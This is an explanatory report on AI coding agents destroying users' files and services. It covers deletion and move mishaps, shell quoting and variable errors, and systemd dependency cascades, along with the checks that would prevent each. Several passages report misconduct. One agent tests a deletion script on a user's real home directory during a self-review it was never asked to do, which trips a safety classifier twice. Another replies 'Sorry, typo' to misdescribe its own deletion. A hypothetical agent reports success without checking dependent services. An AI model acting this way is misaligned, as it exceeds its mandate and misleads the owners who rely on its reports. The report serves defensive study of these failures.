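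In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, the agent explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Davidov's approval covered Office files, and the agent never asked its promised question about important files because it thought the folder was empty. The `rmdir` command deletes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise reports an error, so using it instead would have left the files intact.

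The photographs weren't in the Trash, because they had been deleted through the terminal. iCloud had already synchronised the deletion, so they were gone from there too. The couple hadn't set up Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program, and disk-recovery software found nothing. Davidov then called Apple, whose support staff pointed him to a feature that restores files for 30 days after they leave iCloud Drive, and tens of thousands of files began to download. Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com* gives the same 30-day limit and excludes files the user has permanently removed. The family got the photographs back because the folder happened to be in iCloud Drive and somebody noticed the loss within a month. The details come from Davidov's posts, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the case as an allegation.

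### The 700-gigabyte deletion

In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost a home directory to an agent that was building a safer way to delete files. Agents had been filling `/tmp`, the standard folder for temporary files on Linux and macOS, with gigabytes of leftover files. *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes a plan for Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and delete that part later. Fable pointed out that an agent left open in a terminal for a week might still need its files, and wrote a script to detect agents that were still running.

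Guillemot found the script too complicated. Fable then began an unrequested critical review of its own design. The review set off Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and the harness switched to an older model each time, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead a deletion to files elsewhere on the disk. It wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by telling it to delete Guillemot's home directory. The script should have refused, but afterwards the home directory was gone and the junk in `/tmp` was still there. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* puts the loss at 700 gigabytes, including a week's work.

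The accounts differ on the cause. Guillemot wrote that the safeguard failed the test. According to 24 Канал's *Искусственный интеллект Claude случайно удалил 700 гигабайт данных с компьютера разработчика* (2026), which draws on the Tom's Hardware report, the safeguard correctly recognised the home directory as a dangerous target, but the cleanup step after the test reused the variable holding that target and deleted the directory. The article also suggests that the newer Fable model might have caught the conflict, but one accident can't establish that.

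On both accounts, the agent had identified the home directory as worth protecting, but it misjudged by using the directory as test material. A test of a safeguard has to allow for the safeguard failing, and here failure meant losing everything Guillemot had stored in the directory. A folder of worthless files outside `/tmp` would have tested the same restriction at almost no risk.

Guillemot had no daily backups, but many of the files were on GitHub. Others survived as fragments in Git records, session logs and `/tmp` itself, and another agent, Codex, pieced some of them back together.

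## Deletion commands that reach the wrong place

An agent can choose the right folder to delete and still delete a different one, because the shell fills in variables and interprets quotation marks before passing the path to the delete program. The operating system then works out which folder that path refers to. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, such errors are less common than misjudgements, but they can be far more destructive, because an empty or broken path often refers to a home directory or the top of a drive.

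### How text becomes a path

On Linux and macOS, the shell processes a command in roughly this order:

1. It splits the line into words at the spaces, except where quotation marks hold words together.
2. It replaces a tilde (`~`) at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory, and each variable, such as `$CACHE`, with its value.
3. It splits the values of unquoted variables again wherever they contain spaces, and replaces wildcards such as `*` with the names of matching files.
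4. It removes the quotation marks and passes the resulting list to the program.

The program then gives each path to the operating system. A path beginning with `/` starts at the top of the folder tree. Any other path is relative, meaning it starts from the working directory, the folder the shell is currently in. The operating system also follows links along the way. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a valid path to the wrong place, and the program then reports no error.

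In these examples, the user's home directory is `/home/ana`:

| Source of the error | Command | Intended target | Actual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unset variable | `rm -rf "$CACHE"/*` | Contents of the cache folder | `/*`, everything at the top of the folder tree |
| Unquoted space | `rm -rf /home/ana/Old Photos` | The folder `Old Photos` | `/home/ana/Old`, and `Photos` in the working directory |
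| Tilde | `rm -rf ~` | A stray folder named `~` | `/home/ana` |
| Failed change of directory | `cd build; rm -rf *` | Contents of `build` | Contents of the folder the shell was already in |
| Link | A script that empties `mirror` and every folder it finds inside | The copies in `mirror` | The copies, and the originals that a link in `mirror` leads to |

The Linux version of `rm` won't delete `/` itself. This safeguard doesn't help in the first row, because the shell has already turned `/*` into a list of ordinary folders such as `/home` and `/usr`.

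### Variables and the GPT-5.6 deletions

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, users of Codex began to report missing files. The investor Matt Shumer wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had "just accidentally deleted almost all" of the files on a Mac. OpenAI investigated a handful of these reports, and Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex, published the findings. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, republished them on his blog.

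According to Sottiaux, the deletions most commonly happened when Codex was in full access mode without a sandbox or auto review, which automatically rejects high-risk actions. The model tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

An agent can have a sensible reason to change `HOME`. Many programs keep their settings in the home directory, so pointing the variable at an empty folder lets a test start clean. Sottiaux's statement doesn't include the commands, but two lines are enough to produce the same result:

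```
HOME=/tmp/job run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only for the program `run-tests`. On the second line, `HOME` still has its old value, so the command deletes `/home/ana` instead of `/tmp/job`. The same thing can happen if the harness starts a new shell for every command, because a variable set in one shell is lost when that shell closes.

A new variable name would have been safer. If the agent had used `TASKDIR` and its value had been lost, `rm -rf "$TASKDIR"` would have received an empty path and deleted nothing. But when a temporary value of `HOME` is lost, the variable points to the user's own files again.

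Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) quotes the measures that Sottiaux announced in July:

- updating the developer message, the standing instructions that the model receives from OpenAI;
- guiding more users towards safer permission modes;
- adding safeguards to the harness.

OpenAI had already begun on the harness. A release on 16 July recognised more forms of the forced `rm` command as dangerous, according to Vaughan, in *The Agentic Blast Radius*. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists a more specific set of measures:

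- instructing Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`;
- strengthening the automated checks on high-risk deletion commands;
- adding reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour.

The instruction about system variables addresses the cause most directly, but unlike the automated checks, it works only if the model follows it.

Sottiaux said that the deletions happen "extremely rarely", though the handful of investigated reports are too few to establish a rate. The maker confirmed the cause, so it is better established than in most cases of this kind, which rest on one user's post.

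### Quotation marks and spaces

Quotation marks are harder to get right when one shell starts another, because each shell interprets them in turn. The CyberSec Guru, a security site, describes how Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to clear an application's cache for Udaya Kumar P L, who directs a project to preserve inscriptions in Bengaluru. The agent's command searched for cache folders and started a second shell for each one. It was supposed to give the second shell the folder's path under the name `$1`. The important part was:

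```
sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*"
```

A shell fills in variables inside double quotation marks, so the first shell replaced `$1` before the search began. It had no value for `$1`, so the second shell received `rm -rf ""/*`, which targeted `/*` instead of the contents of each cache folder. Single quotation marks around the inner command would have left `$1` for the second shell to fill in.

The agent was working in Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux inside Windows and normally shows the Windows drives as folders under `/mnt`. Deleting `/*` can therefore remove Windows files too. The command also discarded its error messages, so the agent was less likely to notice a problem.

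Windows has two common shells with different quoting rules, PowerShell and the older `cmd`. In February 2026 a user asked Codex for a PowerShell script to remove `__pycache__` folders, which hold compiled code that Python can recreate. The script deleted the contents of the user's F: drive, including project files, according to Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026), which relies on one Reddit post. The script put backslashes before its quotation marks and passed the deletion from PowerShell to `cmd`. A command of this form has the same flaw:

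```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"F:\app\__pycache__\""
```

In many programming languages, a backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the text. PowerShell uses a different character for this, so it ends the text at the second quotation mark, just after the backslash. The first path that `rmdir` receives is then `\`, the top of the current drive. `/s` deletes everything inside a folder, and `/q` turns off the confirmation.

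Google's Antigravity, a programming tool whose agent can run terminal commands, has erased several users' entire drives. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026) describes a December 2025 case in which the agent erased a drive after Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, asked it to sort through files. The account includes neither the command nor any confirmation from Google, so the mechanism can't be identified.

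On 29 January 2026, the developer Qu Jiangfeng asked Antigravity to remove `node_modules` folders, which hold downloaded code, from a path containing a folder called `Obsidian Vault`. The agent's `rmdir` command wiped drive E: instead. TMTPost's *Deleting Database and Emails*, a contributed column, attributes the loss to the space in the folder's name and an error in the agent's quoting. It adds that three sandbox tests reproduced the fault every time a path contained a space, but it doesn't identify who ran them or include confirmation from Google.

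The space can't fully explain the deletion, because it would have split the path into two, beginning `E:\Obsidian` and `Vault\`, and neither is the top of the drive. A faulty quotation mark like the one in the Codex script would explain the rest. It would also fit the tests, since an agent might add quotation marks only when a path contains a space.

*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that on 21 July 2026 the Antigravity agent ran `rmdir /s /q \` on drive C:, which also held Windows. The user had told it to delete the working folders from that session. The user later recovered most of the files from cloud storage but had to reinstall the operating system. The account comes from one user, who got the command from the agent's own explanation.

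### The tilde

In December 2025 a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old code repository. The agent ran:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names are folders in the repository. The last is the home directory, which holds the user's desktop, documents and saved passwords. A person skimming the command before approving it would see three correct names and could easily miss the two characters at the end. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation that Claude gave after reading the log, and Campfyre's *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces the Reddit post that the case is based on.

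Neither account establishes why the agent added them. One known trap is that the shell doesn't expand a tilde inside quotation marks, so `mkdir "~"` creates a folder named `~`. Anyone who later tries to remove that folder with `rm -rf ~` deletes the home directory instead. The safe form is `rm -rf ./~`, because the tilde no longer comes first.

### Relative paths and unfamiliar notation

A relative path depends on which folder the shell is in when the command runs. If an agent writes `cd build; rm -rf *` and `build` doesn't exist, the first command fails and the second empties the folder the shell was already in. Replacing the semicolon with `&&` prevents this, because the second command then runs only if the first succeeds.

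`&&` doesn't help if the change of directory succeeds but doesn't do what the agent expects. Without the `/d` option, running `cd D:\build` from drive C: in `cmd` reports no error but leaves the shell on C:, so a deletion that follows acts on the old folder. Harnesses also differ in whether they keep the working directory between tool calls, so a relative path that was correct in one call may be wrong in the next.

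In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 ran `rm -rf` on a user's Windows profile folder, `C:\Users\harih`, according to a Reddit user's post reported by Tom's Hardware. The user had asked it to make a backup, and it was working in a Unix-style shell that writes `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`. The agent seems to have expected the Windows form, so it mistook the correct path, `/c/Users/harih/`, for a backup it had created in the wrong place.

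The agent then replied "Sorry, typo", but the command contained no typing error. It deleted exactly the folder it named, so a syntax check would have found nothing wrong. Converting the path to its Windows form first might have revealed the mistake.

### Links, junctions and 48,000 files

A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another location on the disk. Standard delete commands generally remove the link and leave its target alone, but a script that opens each folder and deletes the files it finds may follow the link and delete the files in the target.

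In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of a project that analysed historical stock-options data. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The mirror contained 614 junctions, according to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026). The script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files in the folders they pointed to.

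Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. Only 7,332 were in the old mirror, the intended target. The other 48,218, or 87% of the total, were in the live project and included the files that held its Git history. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the numbers come from the developer's own analysis in a Reddit post that has since been deleted. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

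### How fast a deletion runs

The developer put the time at 103 seconds, which for 48,000 files is about 466 deletions a second. At that rate, a person who notices at once but takes ten seconds to react would lose about 4,700 files. Keeping the loss below 100 files would mean reacting within about a fifth of a second.

The agent is usually no faster to notice the mistake. A harness normally returns a command's result only after the command has finished, so the model can't detect that the wrong files are being deleted while it is happening. In the junction case, the agent warned the developer only after its script had ended.

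Pressing a stop button may not end the deletion either, because the delete program runs separately from the model. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user asks for the Stop button to end the running program and everything it has started. Such a button would have been useful to Saw_Moe, who describes in *Claude deleted my one week work!* how an Antigravity agent tried to delete a folder named `[id]` and instead deleted the source code of a whole web application. The command ran for more than 16 minutes. Someone replying on Google's forum apologised and passed the report to internal teams but didn't confirm the cause.

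### Checks before and during a deletion

Six checks can catch commands that reach the wrong place, and each has a gap:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve the full path | Tildes, relative paths and variables that lead somewhere unexpected | Links deeper inside the folder |
| Require the path to lie under a named folder | The home directory or the top of a drive | A wrong folder inside the named one, such as Saw_Moe's application |
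| Refuse links | The junctions in the mirror | Other drives that appear as ordinary folders |
| Stop on an unset variable | The empty `$1` in the cache command | A variable with the wrong value, such as `HOME` |
| Count files and bytes first | Deletions far larger than the task requires | A small folder of valuable files |
| Cap deletions per minute | A fast mass deletion, if somebody is there to stop it | Any deletion that nobody notices |

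The first two checks belong together because resolving a path is useful only if something then compares it with a limit. The comparison has to go folder by folder. If a script checks only that the path begins with `/home/ana/work`, it will also accept `/home/ana/work-archive`. The comparison also has to use the path that the delete program will receive, after the last shell has processed it. In the cache command, a check on the original text would have tested only `$1`.

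OpenAI's documentation for Codex includes an example of why resolving a path matters. In the default sandbox, Codex can write to the current project but not to `.git`, where Git keeps its records. When `.git` is only a small file that gives the location of the real folder, Codex protects that folder too, because otherwise it could still change the records.

Letting a program delete files in only one folder is safer than giving it a list of forbidden folders, because people move their folders to places the list doesn't cover. In the Codex thread, a user who had moved Downloads, Documents and Videos from drive C: to drive D: lost about 240 gigabytes from `D:\Downloads` and other folders. A rule protecting everything under `C:\Users` would not have covered those folders.

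A script that refuses links needs a test for every type of link. Python's standard test for symbolic links doesn't recognise junctions, but newer versions have a separate test for them. Rejecting any folder that contains a link would block many legitimate clean-ups, so deleting the link itself without following it is more practical. The script still has to check each subfolder as it reaches it, because resolving the top folder's path doesn't detect links inside the folder.

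In Bash, a common Linux shell, `set -u` stops a script when it uses a variable that has not been set. It still allows a variable that is set but empty. Writing `${CACHE:?}` instead of `$CACHE` stops the command in both cases. Neither check would have prevented the GPT-5.6 deletions, because `HOME` had a valid value.

A count is useful only if it covers the same files as the deletion. If the agent had measured the mirror with a program that doesn't follow links, it would have found 7,332 files, a reasonable number for an old copy, and its script would still have deleted 55,550. Listing the files first and deleting only those on the list is safer. An unattended run also needs a limit set in advance, because nobody is there to judge whether the number looks too high.

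With a cap of 1,000 deletions a minute, clearing the 7,332 files in the old mirror would have taken just over seven minutes. A person who reacted ten seconds after the script entered the live project would have lost about 167 files instead of 4,700. With nobody watching, the script would still have deleted all 55,550 files in 56 minutes, so an unattended run also needs a limit on total deletions. A limit of 8,000 would have allowed the planned work and stopped the script after it deleted between 668 and 8,000 live files, depending on when it entered the junctions.

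## Moves and overwrites that destroy files without an error

A move or an ordinary save can destroy a file without any delete command in the run's log. Zhong and colleagues found more damaging writes (44%) than deletions (39%) in their reports. Checking for delete commands doesn't help much here, because a command that renames a photograph looks the same whether or not it overwrites another one.

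### Renaming and copying

Moving a file within one disk only renames it, so the move needs no space for a second copy and either completes or leaves the file where it was. Moving a file between disks is riskier because the file has to be copied.

If a copy stops partway, for instance because the disk fills up, the command keeps the original, since it deletes a file only after copying it successfully. GNU's manual for the Linux `mv` gives the example of moving three folders when the copy of the second one fails. The first folder ends up on the new disk, and the other two stay on the old one. All the files still exist, but an agent that assumes the move worked and wipes the old disk would destroy the two folders left there.

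A failed copy can also destroy the file already at the destination. `mv` removes any existing file with the same name before it starts copying, so if the disk fills up, that file is lost, although the incoming file is still on its original disk. A power cut can leave an incomplete copy under the correct name. An agent that later finds the same name in both places might mistake the original for a duplicate and delete it, unless it compares the contents.

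### When the destination folder is missing

`mv` on Linux and macOS and `move` on Windows can both move and rename files. The command `mv budget.xlsx Archive` moves the spreadsheet into `Archive` if a folder named `Archive` exists, and otherwise renames the spreadsheet to `Archive`. tldr's *move*, a short guide to the Windows command, gives the same rule. The spreadsheet still exists after the rename, but if the agent then runs `mv letters.docx Archive`, the letters replace it.

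Moving many files with one command is usually safer than moving them one at a time. According to the Windows help text reproduced on CodeProject, users can specify a new file name only when moving a single file. In PowerShell, if the destination folder doesn't exist, the first file takes the folder's name and the command then reports that the file already exists, according to Microsoft. With separate moves, the Windows Command Prompt requests confirmation before overwriting anything, but Microsoft notes that it doesn't do so when running a batch script (a file of commands). The user can also turn off the confirmation request.

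This is what happens when an agent moves several files to a folder that doesn't exist:

| Shell | One command with a wildcard | A separate command for each file |
|---|---|---|
| Command Prompt, typed by hand | Stops with an error | Asks before each overwrite |
| Command Prompt, batch script | Stops with an error | Each file silently replaces the last |
| PowerShell | Renames the first file, then reports an error | Renames the first file, then reports an error |
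| Linux and macOS | Stops with an error | Each file silently replaces the last |

A script that renames a large batch of files usually loops through the folder and runs a separate command for each file.

### The Gemini CLI loss of July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, on a Windows computer. Gupta asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files to a folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. The agent couldn't rename its own working folder, so it tried to create a new folder beside it and then ran:

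```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The two dots stand for the parent folder, in this case the desktop. Gupta looked there and found no new folder. After several searches, the agent wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically" and suggested that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". Google didn't answer Mashable's request for comment. Mashable's report appears in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files, Then Just Admits 'I Have Failed You'*.

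WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) gives the usual explanation for the lost files. The destination folder never existed, so Windows renamed each file to the folder's name, and each file overwrote the previous one until only the last was left.

That doesn't match the documented behaviour of the command above. The Command Prompt should have stopped with an error, and PowerShell should have renamed one file and left the others alone. In either shell, most of the files would have stayed in the original folder, which the agent described as empty. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* points to a purported record of the "full powershell conversation", but an agent started from PowerShell may run its commands in another shell.

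The explanation comes from Gupta's own analysis, which Gupta wrote with AI help after admitting to almost no knowledge of the Windows command. Programmers picked it apart on the discussion site Hacker News, in a thread that frontpage copied:

- One commenter wrote that the wildcard command aborts with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file".
- Another insisted that it creates the missing folder. The files might then have been intact somewhere that nobody looked, though this contradicts Microsoft's account of PowerShell.
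- A third pointed out that the overwriting should have left one file named `anuraag_xyz project`, and the agent's output showed no such file.

Separate moves in a batch script would produce the loss WinBuzzer describes. Gemini CLI may have run its commands that way, but the command Gupta published is a single wildcard move, so the overwriting remains a plausible guess. More clearly, the agent never confirmed that the folder existed. A check between creating the folder and moving the files would have revealed a missing folder before any files moved.

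### The 883 photographs

There is less doubt about *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, a report on the user forum for Cursor. A Mac user asked Cursor's agent to rename about 883 JPEG files, keeping the number in each name, and to leave about 250 other files in the folder alone. The agent wrote a loop that relied on `BASH_REMATCH`, a variable in which Bash stores the parts of a name that match a pattern. The Mac was using a different shell, zsh, where that variable is normally empty. This simplified loop has the same fault:

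```
for f in old_*.jpg; do
  [[ $f =~ _([0-9]+) ]]
  mv "$f" "new_${BASH_REMATCH[1]}.jpg"
done
```

In Bash, `old_0001.jpg` becomes `new_0001.jpg`, but zsh drops the number, so every photograph becomes `new_.jpg` and replaces the previous one. The user was left with one file of about 50 kilobytes and found no local snapshots to restore from. The 250 other files were untouched.

This is only one user's account, but the surviving file is what such a loop would leave in zsh. The person who replied on the forum accepted the explanation, suggested data-recovery software and put the chances of recovery at "medium". The chances may be lower on a recent Mac, because solid-state drives often clear freed space soon after a deletion.

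The folder held about 1,133 files before the run and 251 after it. The count first dropped after the second rename, so a script that checked the count after each rename and stopped at the first drop would have lost one photograph instead of 882.

### Name collisions

A loop that works exactly as intended can also destroy files if some of them already share a name. If three camera folders each hold `IMG_0001.JPG` to `IMG_1000.JPG`, and an agent moves the photographs one by one into a single folder, the second thousand replace the first and the third thousand replace the second. Of the 3,000 photographs, 1,000 remain, all from the last folder. Every move succeeds, and the three old folders are empty, as the owner would expect.

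When files are moved into one folder and each overwrites any file with the same name, only one file per name remains. Many cameras number their pictures with four digits and start again after 9999, so moving 15,000 photographs from one camera into a single folder this way under their original names would destroy at least 5,001 of them.

On Linux, moving all three sets with one `mv` command avoids this, because the GNU version won't replace a file that the same command has just put there. A loop that runs `mv` separately for each file doesn't have this protection.

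Names that differ only in capitalization can also collide. Linux normally treats `Report.txt` and `report.txt` as two files, while Windows and macOS normally treat them as one. When an agent copies both from a Linux disk to a Mac, the second can replace the first. Renaming `report.txt` to `Report.txt` on a Mac can also lose the file. If the agent first checks whether `Report.txt` exists, the check will find the original file under its old name. If the agent then deletes that file to free the name, it deletes the only copy.

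On Linux and macOS, `mv -n` moves files without overwriting existing ones. In the camera example, it would move the first 1,000 photographs and leave the other 2,000 in their old folders. Some versions don't report an error when they skip a file, so an agent could assume that everything had moved and delete the old folders. Using `rmdir` to delete the folders would prevent this loss, because it removes only empty ones.

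GNU's `mv` can also keep the file it replaces if run with the `--backup` option. By default, it keeps only one old version, marked with a tilde. When a third photograph with the same name arrives, the second becomes the backup and the first is lost, which leaves 2,000 of the 3,000 photographs. One of the Hacker News commenters recommends the option and writes that it won't lose any files, but with the default setting that is true only if no more than two files share a name. The setting `--backup=numbered` keeps them all, but under names like `IMG_0001.JPG.~1~` that photo software may not recognise. Putting the old folder's name in front, as in `beach_IMG_0001.JPG`, is tidier, provided the folder names differ.

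### Checks for a batch of moves

An agent or its script can prevent nearly all of these losses with a few steps:

1. Create the destination folder, then confirm that it exists.
2. Compare the planned names with each other and with the names already in the folder, ignoring capitals on Windows and macOS.
3. Move the files with an option that refuses to replace anything.
4. Check that the number of files and their total size, across the old and new folders together, are the same as before.

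Previewing the whole batch makes the second step easier. For the first, a slash at the end of the destination (`Archive/` instead of `Archive`) adds some protection. The Hacker News commenters posted tests on Linux and Windows in which the slash made a move to a missing folder fail instead of renaming the file. GNU's `-t` option also treats the destination strictly as a folder. But a model may omit the slash, as one commenter noted, so the script still needs the check.

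When moving files between disks, the agent should copy each file, hash the original and the copy, and delete the original only if the hashes match. Immediately after a copy, the computer may read the file from memory instead of from the disk, so the hash may not check what was actually written. For an irreplaceable collection on an external drive, it is worth ejecting and reconnecting the drive before checking the hashes.

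### Overwrites by editing

Programs often save a file by emptying it and then writing the new contents. The command `sort names.txt > names.txt`, meant to alphabetize a list, produces an empty file and no error because the shell empties the file before `sort` reads it. A script that crashes after emptying a file but before finishing the write leaves it blank or partial, and so does a full disk.

In *To the Google Gemini Safety & Alignment Team*, a user reports that a Gemini agent overwrote a working program on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, without making a backup. The agent also hung the session by trying to create a file with `cat >`, which waits for typed input. If the file named in such a command already exists, the shell empties it before `cat` starts waiting.

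The standard protection is to write the new version to a temporary file in the same folder, make sure it is complete, and rename it over the original. Since both files are on one disk, the rename replaces the old version in a single step. If the disk fills up or the script crashes before the rename, only the temporary file is damaged.

This doesn't help when the new contents are wrong. A model that rewrites a whole file to change one line may replace the rest with a placeholder such as "rest of the text unchanged". One Hacker News commenter described GitHub Copilot garbling a file, then announcing that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory. Too little of the original was left in the model's context for that to work.

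An editing tool that replaces one exact passage is safer than rewriting the whole file, because the text outside the passage never passes through the model. When the agent has to rewrite everything, a size check can catch the worst cases, such as a page-number correction that cuts a document from 40 pages to two.

Data can also be lost when the owner and the agent edit the same file. Suppose an agent reads a household budget at 10:00. The owner adds three receipts and saves at 10:04. At 10:06 the agent saves its own version, based on what it read at 10:00, and overwrites the receipts. Programmers call this a lost update. Both saves worked correctly, and the temporary-file method would not have prevented the loss, because it would also have replaced the owner's version.

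To avoid overwriting the owner's edits, the agent can hash the file when it reads it and again just before saving. If the hashes differ, it should read the new version and redo its change there. The owner could still save between the second check and the write, but that gap lasts a fraction of a second instead of six minutes. Some harnesses build this check into their editing tools, though a shell command bypasses it. The check also can't detect the owner's unsaved changes in an open document. Saving those changes later may overwrite the agent's work.

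### The law professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old notes on constitutional law and went to lunch. On 5 November 2026 Baude wrote on X that Claude had meanwhile deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus.

According to IT之家's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude reported the loss before Baude noticed it. Claude listed the lost files as the autumn 2026 syllabus and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It had found one incorrect page reference but hadn't made the requested edits. It asked whether Baude could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try.

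Sigmalive's *Καθηγητής βγήκε για διάλειμμα και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη του διέγραψε τις σημειώσεις* (2026) notes that how the files disappeared and which mode of Claude Baude was using are both unknown. An agent might have replaced the notes with faulty new versions, moved them onto one another or run a delete command. The published message doesn't show which of these happened.

The wording of Claude's message varies between reports. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) has Claude saying in Polish that the files could not be restored, while the Chinese version says only that they had not been restored yet. The Chinese wording fits the facts better, since Baude got everything back from Dropbox.

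### Damage that spreads through synchronised folders

Dropbox, OneDrive and iCloud Drive copy each change in a folder, including an agent's mistakes, to the owner's other devices. If the three camera folders were in Dropbox, the 2,000 photographs would also disappear from the owner's laptop and phone, usually before anyone had opened the new folder. If the folders were shared with relatives, the photographs would disappear from their computers too. Baude could recover the notes because Dropbox keeps deleted files for a while. Many services also keep earlier versions of changed files.

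Moving files out of a synchronised folder has a similar effect. If an agent moves old videos from Dropbox to an external drive, the move succeeds locally, but Dropbox treats it as a deletion and removes the videos everywhere else. The external drive may then hold the only current copy.

When two devices change the same version of a file, many synchronisation services prevent a lost update by keeping both results and labelling one a conflicted copy. This doesn't help when the owner and the agent share a computer, because both save to the same local file. The service receives two ordinary edits in a row and passes on the second.

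A device that was switched off during the accident still has the old files until it reconnects and applies the changes. The owner should start it offline and copy the files out of the synchronised folder before reconnecting it.

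## Service restarts that take other services down

An agent that restarts one service can also stop or restart others that its command doesn't mention. On Linux, each service has a unit file, a short text file that contains its start command and dependencies. Suppose a family computer runs a photo library that keeps its albums in a database. If an agent restarts the database to fix a slow search, one line in the photo library's unit file determines whether the library goes down too.

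### How a stop or restart spreads

The systemd manual page *systemd.unit(5)* defines several kinds of dependency. Each of these lines goes in A's unit file:

- `Wants=B` starts B whenever A starts, but A starts even if B fails.
- `Requires=B` also starts B, and an explicit stop or restart of B then spreads to A.
- `BindsTo=B` does the same, and also stops A if B stops unexpectedly.
- `PartOf=B` spreads stops and restarts from B to A but doesn't start B.
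- `Upholds=B` starts B again whenever it is down while A is running.

This is what happens to A in each case, assuming that B isn't set to restart automatically after a crash:

| Line in A's unit file | Restart of B | Stop of B | Crash of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Wants=B` | A keeps running | A keeps running | A keeps running |
| `Requires=B` | A restarts | A stops | A keeps running |
| `BindsTo=B` | A restarts | A stops | A stops |
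| `PartOf=B` | A restarts | A stops | A keeps running |
| `Upholds=B` | A keeps running | A keeps running, and systemd starts B again | A keeps running, and systemd starts B again |
| `After=B` alone | A keeps running | A keeps running | A keeps running |

"Keeps running" means only that systemd doesn't stop or restart A. A photo library that has lost access to its database may show nothing but errors until somebody restarts it. With `Upholds=`, if an agent stops the database to move its files safely, systemd immediately starts the database again, possibly during the move.

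The effects run in one direction, so restarting the photo library doesn't restart the database. They can also form a chain. If a third service requires the photo library, restarting the database restarts all three.

Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, shows a restart spreading between two monitoring programs, `node_exporter` and Prometheus. The Prometheus unit file contained `PartOf=node_exporter.service`. After a command to restart only `node_exporter`, the logs of both services recorded a stop and a start at 12:02:39. The `systemctl` command, which controls systemd, normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so an agent would miss the second restart unless it checked for one. With the `--show-transaction` option, `systemctl` also lists the jobs that systemd adds for dependent services.

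`After=` and `Before=` control only the order in which services start and stop. If A's unit file contains `After=B`, systemd waits until B has finished starting before it starts A, and at shutdown it stops A first. The line doesn't make systemd start B, or stop A when B stops. If the file has `Requires=B` without `After=B`, systemd starts both at once, so a photo library may look for its database before the database is ready. An agent therefore can't tell from `After=` whether restarting B will also restart A.

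The manual recommends using dependencies sparingly, and often prefers `Wants=` to `Requires=` because it copes better with failing services.

### The stop-then-start trap

An agent that wants to edit a settings file may stop the service, make the edit and start the service again. If A requires B, doing this to B leaves A down. A user describes the sequence in Red Hat's *What is the difference between “systemctl restart” and “systemctl start”?*, a forum thread:

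```
systemctl stop B     # A stops too
systemctl start B    # A stays down
```

When service A requires service B, systemd starts B whenever A starts, but not the reverse. A single `systemctl restart B` restarts both, whereas stopping B and then starting it separately leaves A stopped. Stapelberg (2024), a programmer who blogs about running Linux servers, calls such dependencies "footguns" because it is easy to forget to start the dependent services again.

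An agent can easily miss this if it checks only B, finds it running and reports success. The family then discovers days later that the photo library is down. The agent can catch the problem by saving a list of running services before the stop and comparing it with a new list afterwards.

launchd on macOS has no equivalent of systemd's `Requires=`, so restarting one service leaves the others running, whether or not they still work. On Windows, services can declare dependencies, but the Service Control Manager won't stop a service while others that depend on it are running. An agent may respond by adding `-Force` to PowerShell's `Stop-Service` command, which also stops the dependent services, and they stay stopped when the first service is started again.

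### Why a restart is riskier than it looks

systemd carries out a restart as a stop followed by a start, according to Arch Linux's *systemd.service(5)*. If the start fails, a service that was working a moment ago is down.

A service can fail to restart because of changes unrelated to the agent's task. A running program usually keeps the code and settings it loaded when it started, so a restart puts into effect every edit and update made since the last one. If someone mistyped a line in the database's settings three weeks ago, the database works until its next restart. The agent may then look for the fault in its own latest change. Some services can reload their settings without stopping, which is safer. If a reload times out, systemd leaves the service running with the old configuration.

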